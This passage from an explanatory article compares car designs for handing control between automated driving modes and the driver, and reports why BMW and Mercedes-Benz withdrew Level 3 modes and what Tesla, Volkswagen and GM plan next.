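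For this reason, dropping the unsupervised mode doesn't necessarily make a car safer. In the new S-Class, Mercedes-Benz has replaced its Level 3 mode with a supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro. WardsAuto reports that this system lacks the full set of backups that keep a Level 3 car operating after a failure. To reach Level 3, Mercedes-Benz would mainly have to add redundant steering, braking and power. The old mode was limited to 40 mph in the United States, whereas the companion hands-free feature will work at up to 85 mph. A driver who broke the rules by reading a message at 85 mph would be travelling twice as fast as one allowed to read it in the old mode, and in a car less able to cope with a failure. The overall effect on safety depends on how many drivers obey the rules, which sales figures for either mode don't measure.

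### Four designs at the end of a motorway

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with traffic lights at the end of a motorway at 90 km/h. The map shows the junction well in advance. In a car with an unsupervised mode, the driver is answering email. The designs differ in what the driver has to do before the car reaches the lights.

| Design | What the driver must do | If the driver does nothing |
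|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode only | Keep watching, and intervene if the car does not stop for a red light | The car may warn the driver and stop, or drive into the junction |
| Unsupervised, then manual | Look up, take in the traffic, then steer and brake | The car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Unsupervised, then supervised | Look up, take in the traffic, then watch what the car does | The car keeps driving and relies on its checks of the driver |
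| Unsupervised, with a safe stop guaranteed | Nothing, unless they want to drive on | The car stops in as safe a place as it can reach |

If a car offers only supervised driving, the driver has been responsible for watching all along, so that duty doesn't change at the junction, though other duties may. According to DeMattia, Mercedes-Benz's hands-free feature can take an exit by itself, but its city system requires hands on the wheel. So the driver still has to notice a mode change, although a less demanding one. The greater danger is that their attention has lapsed during the previous hour. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because drivers of the second car know they have to handle every light themselves.

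**Switching directly from unsupervised to manual driving** makes it clearest who is driving, and it is what most people in the online survey expected. A car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 330 metres to stop from 90 km/h. If it also gave the driver 20 seconds to watch the road first, it would have to start about 830 metres before the junction. That is easy with a map, and the driver loses only 20 seconds of email time. However, the driver may still take over before those 20 seconds are up. A car with no supervised mode would work the same way here, and its driver could not expect it to keep steering after the handover.

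When the car changes from unsupervised to supervised driving, the driver can study the traffic while the car steers, but may also keep reading because the car feels no different. UN rules prohibit the car from making this change by itself, though a driver may be able to choose it. A more cautious design would keep the car in unsupervised mode until the driver had watched the road for 20 seconds and confirmed the change. The driver would still be supervising when the car reached the lights, and would face the difficulties that Koopman describes.

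**Unsupervised driving with a guaranteed safe stop** is Level 4, and the driver may be asleep. Safety no longer depends on the driver responding in time, but the car needs backup systems and somewhere to stop. A stop in a live lane can be deadly, as it was for the driver of the stationary Honda in San Antonio. The maker could reduce that risk by planning the stop at a service area before the motorway ends. A driver who chooses to take over while the car is moving still needs time to take in the traffic around them. If the car also has a supervised mode, the guaranteed stop doesn't prevent mode confusion, because the driver can still mistake that mode for the unsupervised one.

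The end of a motorway is an easy test because the car can predict it. Heavy rain or a dirty sensor may not leave time for 20 seconds of watching. Both designs that rely on the driver then work much less well, and the car's ability to keep going or stop by itself matters more than which mode comes next.

### Why makers paused Level 3

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both withdrawn the unsupervised modes described earlier from their updated flagship models. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that both companies considered Level 3 expensive and usable in only a few situations. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, paused its own programme because of cost, technical difficulties and limited demand, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand*. St. John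 and Householder reported that by October 2026 no passenger cars with eyes-off driving were in production.

BMW had charged €6,000 for its Level 3 mode, which, according to BMWBlog, did not work in roadworks or at toll plazas. When BMW dropped the mode, it cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. A spokesperson quoted in Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* also blamed the cost of the system, its validation and regulatory monitoring. BMW's new supervised system allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026), which expects sales of such systems to grow much faster than Level 3 sales until 2030.

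Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation and the value of the mode to customers. It had approval only in California and Nevada, and state-by-state approval is slow. The company still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

These reasons don't show whether drivers took over safely, since a maker can drop a product for commercial reasons whatever its safety record. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues link the commercial setbacks to frequent take-over requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers engaged. Both are interpretations rather than crash data. But limiting a mode to slow traffic and good weather makes it easier to make safe and also harder to sell, so safety can affect demand.

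### What makers plan next

| Maker | Planned mode | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Supervised, hands-free on approved highways | Early access in California in December 2026; rest of the US in spring 2027 |
| Tesla | Unsupervised, in customers' cars | Its robotaxi zones, second quarter of 2027 |
| Volkswagen | Unsupervised (Level 3) | China, second half of 2027 |
| General Motors | Unsupervised on highways | Cadillac Escalade IQ, 2028 |

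GM (2025) plans to use turquoise lights across the dashboard and on the outside mirrors to show when its unsupervised mode is active. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that some industry executives think cars that pass control back and forth with the driver raise difficult safety and liability questions and may not attract enough buyers.

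Anderson says General Motors is not developing Level 3 at all. Walford reports that Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and those that don't, and that the company intends to skip it. Yet DRIVEN Car Guide's *GM announces 'eyes-off' driving system to debut in 2028 Escalade IQ* reported that a human would still have to handle exits at launch. The two statements are compatible if the car can always reach a safe stop when nobody takes over at the exit. If it sometimes needs the driver to avoid danger, it is a Level 3 car whatever the company calls it. The test vehicles have the redundant steering, braking and power that a guaranteed stop would require, but this does not prove that the car can always make one.

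Volkswagen's ID. Unyx 06 and 07 are due to be its first models with Level 3, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. Both are already available with a supervised highway mode. Unless Volkswagen removes that mode, it will have to decide whether the driver goes back to supervising the car or to driving it when Level 3 ends.

Tesla has promised cars that drive their owners anywhere, but its plan is narrower. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explains that owners would first add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages. That fleet covers small parts of six US metropolitan areas and largely stays off highways, so the switch to supervised driving would usually come at the edge of a zone rather than at the end of a motorway. Outside the zones, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) still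 makes the driver responsible at all times, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out. An owner could therefore have to start supervising from one street to the next, even though the car drives much the same way on both.

Tesla also says that it may deliver the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that customers won't be able to use it. Because its owner cannot take over, the car can go only where its automation is able and allowed to drive.
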